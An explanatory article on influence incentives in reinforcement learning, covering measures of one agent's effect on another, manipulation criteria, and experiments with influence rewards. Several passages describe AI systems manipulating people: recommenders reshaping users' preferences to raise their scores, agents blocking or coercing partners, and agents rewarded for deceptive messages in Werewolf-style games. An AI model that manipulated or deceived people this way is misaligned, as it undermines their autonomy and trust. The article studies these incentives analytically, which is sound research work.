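# Influence incentives in reinforcement learning: rewarding or penalising an agent for changing another agent's behaviour

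## What an influence incentive is

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an *agent*, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward after each action, and training adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. The environment often includes someone or something else that acts, such as a person, a robot or another program. If the agent's total reward rises when that other party behaves differently, the objective contains an *influence incentive*. The incentive is a property of the objective, so it exists whether or not the designer intended it and whether or not the agent ever acts on it.

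The agent in training is the *learning agent*. The other party is its *partner*, even when the two compete.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

At every time step the environment is in some *state*. In a kitchen game the state would be where each cook stands, what each one holds and what is in the pots. The learning agent takes an *action*. Its *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and the policy is what training changes. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, a single number. The rewards added together are the *return*, and the *horizon* is the number of future steps over which training adds them up. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, write the standard goal as finding the policy π that maximises

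$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

where s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t, R is the reward, H is the horizon and E_π is the average over everything that can happen under the policy. Many algorithms also discount: a reward i steps away counts only γ^i times its face value, with γ between 0 and 1.

The formula has no separate term for a partner. The next state depends on the partner's action too, but the learning agent controls only its own action, so for the agent the partner's habits are part of how the environment responds. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) fitted a model to recordings of people playing a cooking game, built the model into the game's dynamics, and trained a policy on the resulting one-player problem. An ordinary training algorithm does not distinguish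 a pot that turns onions into soup from a person who picks up a plate when one is within reach, and the highest-scoring policy uses both regularities.

### Two cooks in a kitchen

The cooking game was a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks move about a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry the dish to a serving counter. Each delivery gives both cooks 20 points, so neither can gain at the other's expense. A cook can move up, down, left or right, stand still, or "interact". The effect of interacting depends on the square the cook is facing. For example, it can pick up an onion at the dispenser or set a plate down on a counter. The experimenters scored 400 steps of play.

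Later versions of the game change some details. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) adds tomatoes as a second ingredient. *VS-Bench* (2025), a set of test games for models that handle both images and text, cuts the cooking time to 5 steps and the game to 50 steps. In the version in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024), the cooks can block each other, because neither moves if both head for the same square.

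Suppose a soup is ready. The partner stands near the pot and the serving counter but is carrying an onion, and the learning agent is on the far side of the kitchen, close to the onions. The pair would save time if the partner served the soup and the learning agent fetched the onions. None of the six actions sends a message, but the learning agent can leave a plate on the counter beside the partner. Hong and colleagues show a game in which a human partner then drops the onion and plates the soup. The plate changed the state, and the partner, following their own habits, acted differently in the new state.

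Calling this *influence* means comparing it with a *baseline*, in this case what the partner would have done had no plate appeared. In their work on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues take their baseline from an *inaction policy*, under which the learning agent does nothing at every step. In the kitchen, that would be a cook who stands still all game. This is a slightly odd comparison, because a partner who has to run the kitchen alone behaves differently for many reasons, most of them unrelated to plates.

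### Where the incentive comes from

Some designers add an influence incentive on purpose. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) supplement the environment's reward with an *influence reward*, which grows with the effect of the learning agent's action on what its partners do next. They wanted agents to cooperate in games where selfish play earns more reward in the short run. But *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes the influence reward as a reward for causal effect whether or not the effect benefits the agent or its targets, and Jaques and colleagues concede that an agent may be able to influence another in a non-cooperative way. In the kitchen, an agent could earn this reward by placing a plate where it helps its partner or by standing in a doorway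 and blocking its partner's path.

In other cases, the task reward alone creates the incentive to influence. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns reward for slowing the human driver behind it near roadworks. If the car brakes for no visible reason, the driver learns to overtake it the next time they meet. The car earns more reward over many meetings if the driver trusts and follows it, so a policy that builds trust scores higher even though the reward has no term for trust. The plate example also belongs here, because the game gives reward only for soup.

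Xie and colleagues welcomed the influence, but often nobody wants it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) consider a recommender system, a program that picks posts or videos for its users. The system is scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by getting better at prediction or by changing its users until they are easier to predict. The designer intended only the first, but the score rises either way.

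A designer who wants to stop an agent from influencing users may try to penalise the influence or remove the incentive for it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) takes the first approach, lowering the recommender's score when users' preferences drift away from a set of shifts that the designer trusts. Such an *influence penalty* is an influence reward with its sign reversed. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) takes the second approach. It proposes rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, so that changing the real user's opinions would not increase its reward.

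Penalising influence has a different effect from leaving it out of the objective. Krueger and colleagues distinguish having no incentive to change a person's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. They think having no incentive is often better, because people also change their minds for good reasons, such as a sound argument. Under a penalty, the learning agent loses points for leaving the plate, even if the partner would be glad of it. If the objective omits the influence, the plate's effect on the partner doesn't change the learning agent's score, and the agent may still leave a plate there by chance.

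### What changes in the partner

The plate changes the partner's *next action*, or the next few. Take the plate away and the partner goes back to carrying onions.

A deeper kind of influence changes the partner's *latent strategy*, the hidden plan or habit behind its individual actions. The learning agent never observes this strategy and has to infer it from the partner's behaviour. Suppose soups made only of tomatoes earn double, and the partner, who doesn't know about the bonus, keeps fetching onions. The learning agent can block the partner's path to the onions. Hong and colleagues describe how, after enough blocking, the partner may give up on onions and go for tomatoes even when the path is clear, at which point further blocking is wasted effort. Whether blocking raises the pair's total score depends on the horizon. If the pair loses one ordinary soup (20 points) to blocking and every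 later soup earns 40 points instead of 20, they break even if there is time for one more soup and gain 180 points if there is time for ten.

*Preferences* are the third possible target. Carroll and colleagues, writing on changing reward functions, define them broadly as anything in a person's state of mind that affects how they evaluate what happens, including beliefs and emotions. In Overcooked as it stands, the cooks' preferences don't affect the points, but they would if the partner tasted and rated each soup and the rating were the reward. If onion soup is the quickest to make, a policy that serves it until the partner grows fond of it may then collect more reward than one that cooks what the partner liked at the start. When the learning agent influences actions or strategies, a designer can check afterwards whether the influence helped, using the same points as before. When it influences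 preferences, it changes how the partner rates the soups, so whether anything improved may depend on whether the designer uses the partner's earlier or later ratings.

In a variant from robotics, the learning agent influences a person's actions to learn about that person. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), robots choose actions that lead people into situations where their behaviour reveals their goals. The robot learns more about the person's goal without changing it.

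### Incentive, ability and influence

An incentive to influence, the ability to influence and actual influence are different things, and people often mistake an argument about one for an argument about another.

Everitt and colleagues' formal notion of an incentive to control a variable requires that controlling it be both useful and possible. As a check, Hong and colleagues used a partner that follows a fixed script and fetches onions whatever happens around it. With a tomato bonus, a change in the partner's behaviour would be worth a lot of points, but the learning agent can do nothing to produce one. Influence can also be possible without being useful. In a kitchen where both cooks stand equally far from everything, the agent might still get its partner to take the plate, but no soup would go out any sooner.

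A learning agent may not influence its partner even when it could gain by doing so. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if the behaviour would raise the learner's score. It is *revealed* if the learner, given enough capacity and experience, would learn the behaviour more often than by chance, and *hidden* otherwise. It is *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way. If the kitchen agent is trained to maximise only the current step's reward, it ignores the soup that a plate brings several steps later, so the incentive is hidden. With a longer horizon the incentive is revealed, but an agent that has never happened to put a plate in the right spot may still not pursue it. An agent can also influence its partner without any incentive to do so, for example by setting a plate down just to free its hands.

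Good behaviour in testing is weak evidence about the objective. In Krueger and colleagues' toy environments, simple learners that had ignored an incentive could start to pursue it, even though the reward had not changed, once the experimenters added an outer training loop that periodically replaced the worst learners with copies of the best.

### When influence is manipulation

Influence is a neutral word that also covers what a good teacher does. People call influence they object to *manipulation*, a term with no agreed definition. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) reviewed existing definitions in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* and found that they draw on four criteria: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

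A system has intent, in the sense used here, if its behaviour can be understood as the product of reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. It need not be conscious. This definition separates systematic patterns from flukes, but there is no accepted way to measure intent, and many trained policies contain no explicit plan to inspect. One approach that seems promising is to change the circumstances and see whether the behaviour adapts. If the partner moves to the other end of the kitchen and the agent starts leaving plates there, the placement looks less like an accident.

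Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably a prerequisite for manipulation. In their scheme, influence that a person notices is persuasion if they assent to it and coercion if they do not. Blocking the onions is hardly covert, and Micah Carroll, first author of both this paper and the 2019 Overcooked paper, told Science News, in *AI learned how to sway humans by watching a cooperative cooking game*, that one could see it as a form of coercion. The plate is harder to classify because the partner sees it but may not know why it is there, and Carroll and colleagues admit that they have no general answer to what exactly a person must be unaware of. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which considers the same criteria for legal use, accepts covertness as a good proxy but warns that relying on it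 can backfire.

Harm also needs a baseline. On one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms a person if she would have been better off on balance without it. The plate harms nobody if harm is measured in points. Outside a game, someone has to decide which changes in a person's beliefs or tastes count as damage, and no formula settles that dispute about values. Some writers avoid it by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. That seems too broad, because it would include a program designed to order maths exercises so that pupils learn more, even if a pupil asked for it.

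More recent work has not settled how to define manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and adds that researchers disagree about how to distinguish it from legitimate influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats manipulation as a kind of persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy, whereas Carroll and colleagues treat manipulation and persuasion as separate.

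The remaining criterion, incentive, is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. A system with random settings could manipulate someone by chance, and a system with every incentive to manipulate might never learn how. Designers still have more direct control over incentive than over the other criteria, because they can change it without a theory of what the machine intends or what the person noticed. Carroll and colleagues expect training incentives to account for a significant portion of the manipulative behaviour that systems learn in practice, though they had no measurements to support this judgement. They also note that a language model can pick up manipulative habits by imitating the human writing in its training data, and that adjusting the reward would not address this.

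## How influence on another agent is measured

To reward or penalise influence during training, a designer needs to measure it as a number that the training program can compute. Researchers have proposed several measures, which can give different results for the same behaviour. Some are based on the other agent's next action, and others on its position, score or preferences. They also differ in the baseline used for comparison.

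### The action taken and the actions not taken

The measure of Jaques and colleagues starts from a question about the step that has just passed: what would the partner have done if the learning agent had acted differently? Write *a* for the learning agent's action, *b* for the partner's action and *s* for the situation the partner is in. The partner chooses *b* with probability p(b | a, s). The program replaces *a* with each action the agent could have taken, written ã, and works out the partner's probabilities in each case. It then averages them, giving each ã the weight that the agent's own policy π gives it:

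$$p(b \mid s) = \sum_{\tilde a} p(b \mid \tilde a, s)\,\pi(\tilde a \mid s)$$

This average is the baseline. It describes how the partner behaves in this situation when nobody specifies what the learning agent did. The influence of the actual action is the distance between the partner's actual probabilities and the baseline:

$$c(a) = D_{KL}\big[\,p(b \mid a, s)\,\|\,p(b \mid s)\,\big] = \sum_b p(b \mid a, s)\,\ln\frac{p(b \mid a, s)}{p(b \mid s)}$$

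D_KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Roughly, c(a) measures how much worse someone would predict the partner's action from its average behaviour alone than if they also knew what the agent had just done. With several partners, c(a) is the sum of their divergences.

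Averaging c(a) over the agent's own choices gives the *mutual information* between the two actions:

$$I(A; B \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, D_{KL}\big[\,p(b \mid a, s)\,\|\,p(b \mid s)\,\big]$$

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is the same in both directions, so the direction of influence has to come from the set-up. In the basic version of the method, the learning agent moves first within each time step and the partner sees the move. In a later version, the program compares the agent's action at one step with the partner's action at the next. Jaques and colleagues reward the agent with c(a) for the particular action, rather than with the average, because the agent can then learn more easily which of its actions had an effect.

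It is hard to know p(b | ã, s) for actions the agent never took. In a simulation, the program can query the partner's policy directly. Without that access, the agent has to learn a model of the partner from observation, and a poor model gives a noisy score. When they used a learned model, Jaques and colleagues therefore counted influence only while the partner was in the agent's view. The comparison also has to hold fixed what the partner sees and what it remembers from earlier steps. Otherwise, some of the partner's response to earlier events can be mistaken for a response to the current action. The program can store an artificial partner's memory at every step, but it can't store a person's.

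### The plate in numbers

Suppose the partner plates the soup with probability 0.8 if the agent hands over a plate and 0.2 if it doesn't. If the agent hands over a plate half the time, the baseline probability is 0.5, and handing one over scores

$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} = 0.376 - 0.183 = 0.193 \text{ nats.}$$

Withholding the plate scores the same, by symmetry. If the agent becomes more generous, the baseline moves towards 0.8 and the scores change.

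| How often the agent hands over a plate | Chance that the partner plates the soup | Score for handing over | Score for withholding | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.010 | 0.637 | 0.073 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0 | never happens | 0 |

The partner responds to a plate in the same way in every row, and only how often the agent hands one over differs. When the agent hands over the plate 90% of the time, withholding it scores more than 60 times as much as handing it over, because withholding is less expected. In this example the score falls as more soup is served, and an agent rewarded only for this score would drift back towards handing over the plate half the time. Mutual information cannot exceed the uncertainty in the agent's own action, so an agent that always does the same thing scores zero however strongly its partner reacts.

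The measure also doesn't distinguish helpful effects from harmful ones, so any preference for helping has to come from the task reward. If the example used a blocked doorway instead of the plate, and the partner plated the soup with probability 0.2 when the agent blocked the doorway and 0.8 when it didn't, every score would stay the same. An agent that blocked its partner half the time would earn 0.193 nats a step.

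Jaques and colleagues also tried other ways of comparing the two distributions and found that the results did not depend much on the choice. One of them, pointwise mutual information, is computed from the action the partner actually took, as the logarithm of the ratio p(b | a, s) / p(b | s). If the agent hands over plates half the time, a plate followed by a plated soup scores 0.470 and a plate that the partner ignores scores −0.916. Weighted by 0.8 and 0.2, these average to the same 0.193, so changing the formula in this way does not solve either of the two problems.

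### Prediction from recordings

*Transfer entropy* needs no access to the partner's policy and no imagined actions. Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, derived it for any two systems that someone has recorded over time. For influence running from the agent's actions to the partner's, it is

$$T_{A \to B} = \sum p\big(b_{t+1}, b_t^{(m)}, a_t^{(n)}\big)\,\log\frac{p\big(b_{t+1} \mid b_t^{(m)}, a_t^{(n)}\big)}{p\big(b_{t+1} \mid b_t^{(m)}\big)}$$

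where b_t^(m) stands for the partner's last *m* actions and a_t^(n) for the agent's last *n*. The baseline is the best prediction of the partner from its own past. Transfer entropy is the average improvement in that prediction once the agent's past is available too. Swapping the two parties gives a different number, so the measure has a direction built in.

A measure of influence should take the partner's own past into account, because two agents' behaviour can be correlated without either influencing the other. In one of Schreiber's examples, a chain of coupled equations settles into a regular alternation, so that each link's state reveals its neighbour's. The mutual information between neighbours is 1 bit, although no information passes between them any more. The transfer entropy is zero, because each link's own past already predicts its state perfectly. Mutual information and transfer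 entropy would have the same values for two cooks who have fallen into a fixed routine.

But transfer entropy measures prediction, not causation. Schreiber applied it to the heart rate and breathing of a sleeping patient and found a stronger flow from heart to breath than the reverse, but noted that both could be responding to a common external trigger. In the kitchen, suppose a bell rings when the soup is ready. The agent puts down a plate at once, and the slower partner turns to the pot one step later. The plate predicts the turn, so the transfer entropy is positive even if the partner never looks at the plate. Including the bell in both predictions removes the error, but only if the bell was recorded. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) therefore classes transfer entropy as a measure of observed correlation and not of direct effect.

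Transfer entropy can also miss influence. *Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2015) gives a counterexample based on the exclusive-or rule, which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. For example, two cooks might each toss a coin to decide whether to put down a plate, while a third serves the soup only if exactly one plate appears. Either of the first two could reverse the third cook's action by changing their own. Yet the transfer entropy from each of them is zero, because knowing one cook's choice doesn't help predict the third cook's action unless the other's choice is also known. If the calculation takes the other cook's choice into account, each of the two scores 1 bit, for a total of 2 bits, even though the third cook's decision contains only 1 bit.

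James and colleagues conclude that the bit belongs to the pair and that no measure of this type can divide it between them. They conjecture that measures based on intervention have the same flaw. The counterfactual measure does double-count in this case. If the third cook sees both plates, the measure assigns ln 2 nats (1 bit) to each of the other two. This form of the problem doesn't arise with a single partner and a single learning agent, but in a larger team a reward for influence could credit several agents for the same change.

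Transfer entropy can also run from the partner to the learning agent. Jiang, Croft and Burke (2024), in *Influence-Based Reward Modulation for Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Interaction*, use this direction for robots that meet people in corridors. Their term measures how much the partner's past actions reduce the uncertainty in the *robot's* current action:

$$T = H(P^-) - H(P^+)$$

H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. P⁺ is the robot's distribution over actions given its own recent states and what it has observed of the partner, and P⁻ is the distribution given only its own states. A high score means the robot responds clearly to the person, which Jiang and colleagues expect to make the robot easier to read. Any effect on the person is indirect. A robot could score well on this measure even if its partner ignored it completely, but it would then score zero on the measure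 of Jaques and colleagues.

To compute the two distributions, Jiang and colleagues use the robot's table of Q-values, which estimate the future reward of each action in each situation. The program converts these values into probabilities to get P⁺. For P⁻, it first averages the Q-values over all possible observations of the partner, then converts the averages. Because the dependence is computed directly from the robot's own policy, a hidden bell can't produce a false reading. However, averaging the Q-values first can make the score negative, which true transfer entropy never is. This can happen when the robot is undecided after one observation and nearly certain after another, because the averaged values can look nearly certain too.

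### The partner's next state and the partner's score

A partner who insists on walking through a doorway still ends up somewhere else if the agent is standing in it. The measures so far look at what the partner tries to do. Du, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, look at where it ends up:

$$CI(s_t) = I\big(S^{P}_{t+1};\, A_t \mid s_t\big), \qquad A_t \text{ uniformly random}$$

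Here S^P_{t+1} is the partner's next state and s_t is the learning agent's current state. The baseline is the partner's average next state when the agent picks its action uniformly at random. Random choice rules out common causes, because the action no longer depends on anything else in the kitchen.

Suppose the partner is certain to walk towards the doorway, and the agent can only step into it or stay clear. The partner's action is the same in both cases, so the counterfactual measure is zero. The partner's next position depends entirely on what the agent does, so the next-state measure is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. It is debatable whether an obstacle should count as influence on a person, but somebody who wants to penalise robots for getting in the way would probably prefer the next-state measure.

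The random baseline also changes what the score rewards. In the plate example, if the next state is whether the partner has plated the soup, the measure gives 0.193 nats whether the agent hands over plates always, half the time or never, because the score depends on the situation and not on the agent's action. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell whether a particular action was the cause, only whether the agent has causal influence in the current situation. They want agents to seek out situations where they have this influence. An agent that stands beside its partner and keeps holding a plate would score as well as one that hands the plate over.

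They also prove that whether there is any influence doesn't depend on which random policy the program uses, as long as every action has some chance of being chosen. The size of the influence does depend on it, as the drop from 0.193 to 0.073 showed.

Computing the measure requires a model of how the agent's actions change the partner's state. Du and colleagues train one neural network to predict the next state, which they assume is normally distributed, and another to estimate a lower bound on the mutual information. They approximate the average over random actions with 64 samples. During training, the program also has access to every agent's states and actions, which a robot among unfamiliar agents would not have.

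To tell help from hindrance, a measure has to look at what the change is worth to the partner. In its simplest form, such a measure compares the partner's expected return G after the agent's action with the average over the alternatives:

$$\Delta G(a) = \mathbb{E}[G \mid s, a] - \sum_{\tilde a} \pi(\tilde a \mid s)\,\mathbb{E}[G \mid s, \tilde a]$$

Suppose a plated soup is worth 20 points to the partner and an unplated one nothing, and that handing over a plate raises the partner's expected score by 12 points. If the agent hands over plates half the time, handing one over scores +6 and withholding one scores −6. If it hands them over 90% of the time, the scores are +1.2 and −10.8. The rarer action still moves the score most, but now it lowers it. Because these scores are measured against the agent's own average behaviour, they always average to zero over its choices. A fixed baseline avoids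 this, because compared with never handing over a plate, each plate is worth 12 points however often the agent hands one over.

Jaques and colleagues suggest a similar approach as future work, in which an agent would simulate how its actions affect another agent's expected future reward and so develop a form of "empathy". This is difficult because it requires the partner's reward, which a designer can usually only estimate when the partner is a person.

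### Empowerment

*Empowerment* measures how much an agent could affect the future if it chose its actions for that purpose. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* gives the standard definition, here in the notation of this section:

$$\mathcal{E}(s_0) = \max_{\pi}\; I\big(S_t;\, A_{0:t-1} \mid s_0\big)$$

A_{0:t−1} is a sequence of actions fixed in advance, and S_t is the part of the later state that the designer chooses to look at. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions over action sequences. In information theory, this maximum is the *capacity* of the channel from the agent's actions to S_t.

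If the agent takes one action and the outcome is whether the partner plates the soup, empowerment is again 0.193 nats, because choosing each action with equal probability maximises the mutual information in this symmetric example. The agent keeps that empowerment even if it never touches a plate. Empowerment measures the ability to influence, so a designer can't use it alone to find out whether an agent has influenced anybody.

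Empowerment usually measures how well an agent can control its own future. *Multi-Agent Empowerment* uses it this way and treats the other agents' actions as noise. An "egoistic" agent picks the action that leads to the most empowerment for itself, while an "altruistic" one picks the action that leads to the most empowerment for another agent, which is different from gaining control over that agent. When two mechanically connected agents maximised empowerment, they cooperated if they were about equally strong, and one dominated the other if they were not.

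The measure can also be applied to another agent's future state. Jaques and colleagues describe a video-game opponent, by Guckelsberger and colleagues, that maximises the information between its own actions and the player's future state, among other goals. Agents with this "transfer empowerment" tended to stay near the player. This is a reasonable way to keep their options open, and it shows that an agent can score well with little actual influence on the player.

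Empowerment usually can't be computed exactly, because that would require calculating the channel capacity of a complicated nonlinear system. *Multi-Agent Empowerment* replaces the true dynamics with a linear approximation around what would happen if no agent acted, adds random noise and limits the strength of each agent's actions. This still requires a model of how every agent's actions affect every other agent.

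### Preferences under an inaction policy

In a kitchen where the partner rates the soup, none of these measures looks directly at the partner's taste. Carroll and colleagues, in their work on changing reward functions, define influence on preferences by comparing two histories. Let θ_t be the person's preferences at step t, and let ξ^θ = (θ_0, …, θ_{H−1}) be its path over the whole interaction. The *natural reward evolution* is the distribution of such paths under the inaction policy π_noop. A policy π influences the person's reward function if

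$$P(\xi^{\theta} \mid \pi) \neq P(\xi^{\theta} \mid \pi_{noop})$$

The baseline for influence is how the person would have developed without the system, not how they were at the start. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy material. Whenever the system does nothing, he returns to his natural state of mind. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist and the system keeps showing him the material, his preferences stay the same. The system still influences him by this definition, because his preferences would otherwise have changed.

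The definition only classifies influence as present or absent. A difference of one in a million between the two distributions counts as influence, and so does reaching the same final taste a day earlier. A designer who wants a penalty therefore has to choose a way to measure the distance between the distributions. The definition also doesn't distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones, and it excludes a plate that changes what the partner does without changing what they like.

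Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive for reward influence if *every* optimal policy influences the reward function. If at least one optimal policy leaves the reward function's natural evolution unchanged, there is no incentive by this definition, although training might still find an optimal policy that does influence the reward function.

Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the system, so someone has to predict how that person would have changed without it, or estimate this from other people. It also isn't always clear what counts as inaction. A cook can stand still, but a recommender system has to recommend something to do its job, and even a random or chronological feed would influence people.

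### Delayed effects

The measures differ most when influence takes time. For example, the partner gives up on onions after the agent has blocked the way often enough. The counterfactual measure registers an effect during the blocking. Later, the partner fetches tomatoes even though the path is clear. The earlier blocking has changed its behaviour, but the score is now zero because the agent's current actions make no difference. Using a longer history in the transfer entropy doesn't necessarily help, because the partner's own recent trips for tomatoes already predict the next one. The effect on expected return does count the later soups as a result of the early blocking, provided that the return covers enough future steps and the model of the partner includes learning.

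| Measure | Baseline | Direction | Delay | Causal? | Tells help from harm? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counterfactual influence on actions | Average over the agent's own policy | Agent to partner, set by the order of moves | At most one step | Yes, if the model of the partner is right | No |
| Transfer entropy | Prediction from the target's own past | Either way | Length of the recorded history | Not when estimated from recordings | No |
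| Influence on the next state | Average over uniformly random actions | Agent to partner | One step | Yes, if the model of the dynamics is right | No |
| Effect on expected return | Agent's average behaviour or a fixed action | Agent to partner | As far as the return runs | Yes, if the model of the partner is right | Yes, by the partner's assumed reward |
| Empowerment | None; takes the best mix of action sequences | Agent to whatever part of the future the designer picks | Chosen horizon | Yes, but measures ability only | No |
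| Departure from natural evolution | Inaction policy | Agent to the person's preferences | Whole interaction | Yes, if the prediction without the agent is right | No |

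## Adding an influence term to the reward, positive or negative

A designer can add a measure of influence directly to the reward. Jaques and colleagues use a weighted sum:

$$r_t = \alpha e_t + \beta c_t$$

Here e_t is the task reward at step t, c_t is the counterfactual influence of the learning agent's action on its partners, and α and β are weights the designer chooses. A positive β makes the second term an influence reward, and a negative β makes it an influence penalty. The ratio of the weights determines how much influence counts relative to task reward. With α = 1 and β = 2, half a nat of influence adds as much to the total reward as one point in the task.

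Jaques and colleagues ran their experiments in 2018 and 2019, when agents that each pursued their own reward usually failed to cooperate in games of this kind. Later methods have performed better on other tasks, but most still use the same approach.

### Two games with apples

Five agents played each game. Each had its own neural network, saw only part of the map, and earned 1 point for every apple it picked. In *Cleanup*, apples grow only if an agent cleans a river, and an agent cannot pick apples while it is cleaning. In *Harvest*, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, so a group that picks too quickly ends up with none. In both games, agents could also fire a "fining beam", which took 1 point from the agent that fired it and 50 points from any agent it hit.

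Both games are *social dilemmas*. An agent earns more in the short run by leaving the cleaning or the restraint to others, but everybody earns more if everybody cooperates. Jaques and colleagues therefore used the group's total reward as their main sign of cooperation. They searched training settings at random and reported results for each method's best setting, averaged over five runs with different random seeds.

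### Influence through actions

In the first experiment, a central program had access to every agent's policy during training. Only some agents received the influence reward. At each step, these agents moved first, and the others saw their actions before choosing their own. The program calculated c_t by comparing the rewarded agent's actual action with the alternatives. A rewarded agent could influence only agents without the reward, because otherwise two agents could each wait for the other to move first.

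The best setting gave the influence reward to one agent out of five in Cleanup and three in Harvest. The group's final reward was 190 in Cleanup, compared with 89 for agents trained on the task reward alone, and 1,073 in Harvest, compared with 485. Part of the gain came from seeing the other agents' actions, because agents that could see them but had no influence reward also did better than those trained on the task reward alone, though by less.

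Jaques and colleagues looked at recordings of high-scoring runs to find out what the influential agents were doing. In one Cleanup run, the four ordinary agents wandered about while waiting for apples to grow, but the agent rewarded for influence moved only when it was going after an apple. When it set off towards an apple that another agent couldn't see, the other agent's probable next action changed, because the movement meant that there was an apple in that direction. When it stood still, an agent at the river could tell that no apples had appeared yet. Nobody had programmed this signal. The influence reward favoured it because an agent that moves all the time gives the others no information.

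However, the influenced agents may have had a reason to respond besides the signal. In the best Cleanup setting, they also received the influence reward, which gave them an incentive to react to the rewarded agent whether or not reacting led to apples. Jaques and colleagues mention that this extra reward sometimes helped, but they don't report how much of the Cleanup result depended on it. The best Harvest setting did not use it.

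They also built a small test game in which one agent is locked in a box and another can either let it out or keep eating from an endless supply of apples. An agent with only the task reward never opened the box, but with the influence reward it did so in 88% of games, usually within the first few steps. This shows that the reward can make an agent take a powerful and helpful action, but the game had no powerful action that was harmful. The measure would also give a high score to an agent that used the fining beam to drive a rival off a patch of apples. Jaques and colleagues accept that influence through actions need not be cooperative, and that the outcome may depend on the task and on the balance between α and β.

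### Influence through messages

In the second experiment, every agent also sent one symbol at each step, which all the others received at the next step. The symbols had no meaning at the start. Each agent's network had one output for moving, trained on the task reward alone, and another for choosing symbols, trained on αe_t + βc_t, where c_t now measured how much a symbol changed the listener's next action.

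Agents whose symbols were trained only on the task reward showed almost no sign of using them to coordinate. Agents with the influence reward learned faster and earned more reward for most of training. They also used their symbols more consistently, with each symbol tending to accompany a particular action by the speaker. An agent's influence rose above its own average in fewer than 10% of steps, and in those steps its symbol was a good predictor of the listener's next action.

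In Cleanup, the best setting was α = 0, which gave the part of the network that chose symbols no reward for apples. Jaques and colleagues conclude that influence alone can be enough to train a useful way of communicating. The result is limited, because the agents still learned their movements from apples, and with messages the group scored 166 in Cleanup, less than the 190 of the first experiment. In Harvest, the best setting was α = 1, which kept the task reward.

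### Does an influential message have to help the listener?

Jaques and colleagues argue that influence through messages avoids the weakness of influence through actions. A symbol can't block an agent's path, so the listener is free to ignore it. Training changes the listener's movements only to increase its task reward, so the listener will learn to react to a symbol only if reacting increases that reward. An influential message should therefore contain useful information.

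As evidence, they report that across 100 combinations of settings and seeds, agents influenced by messages more often also tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This fits the argument but does not prove it, since an agent already good at finding apples may be in more situations where a message is worth acting on.

Another limit of the argument is that training protects the listener only from a channel that is harmful *on average*, not from any particular message or from a speaker that is honest about small things and lies about a large one. Suppose a listener gains one apple by following a true message and loses one by following a false message. If 80% of the messages are true, following them all gains 0.6 apples per message on average, so the listener learns to follow them all, including the false ones. Each false message then gives the speaker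 as much influence as a true one.

Whether a speaker has any reason to lie depends on α. When α = 0, as in the best Cleanup setting, the speaker gains nothing by sending a rival the wrong way, because the speaker's symbols earn no reward for apples. When α = 1, as in Harvest, a lie that leaves more apples for the speaker could benefit it. Jaques and colleagues say that their result may depend on repeated encounters, in which a liar loses influence over time, and that one-off encounters don't guarantee this loss. They also cite Crawford and Sobel's result from economics that the amount of information in this kind of talk depends on how far the speaker's and the listener's interests agree. In Harvest, even an honest message telling one agent where the last apples are would help that agent but harm the group.

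*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) provides a counterexample. It uses games such as Werewolf, in which a few hidden "wolves" try to survive the votes of the other players. The influence reward depends on whether a message shifts other players' later actions in the direction the speaker intended. A good player earns this reward when others follow it in voting out a wolf, but a wolf earns it when good players suspect one another or avoid voting for wolves, so the wolf is rewarded for messages that harm the listener. Good players can't avoid this harm by ignoring everyone, because they need honest messages to find the wolves and don't know which messages are honest.

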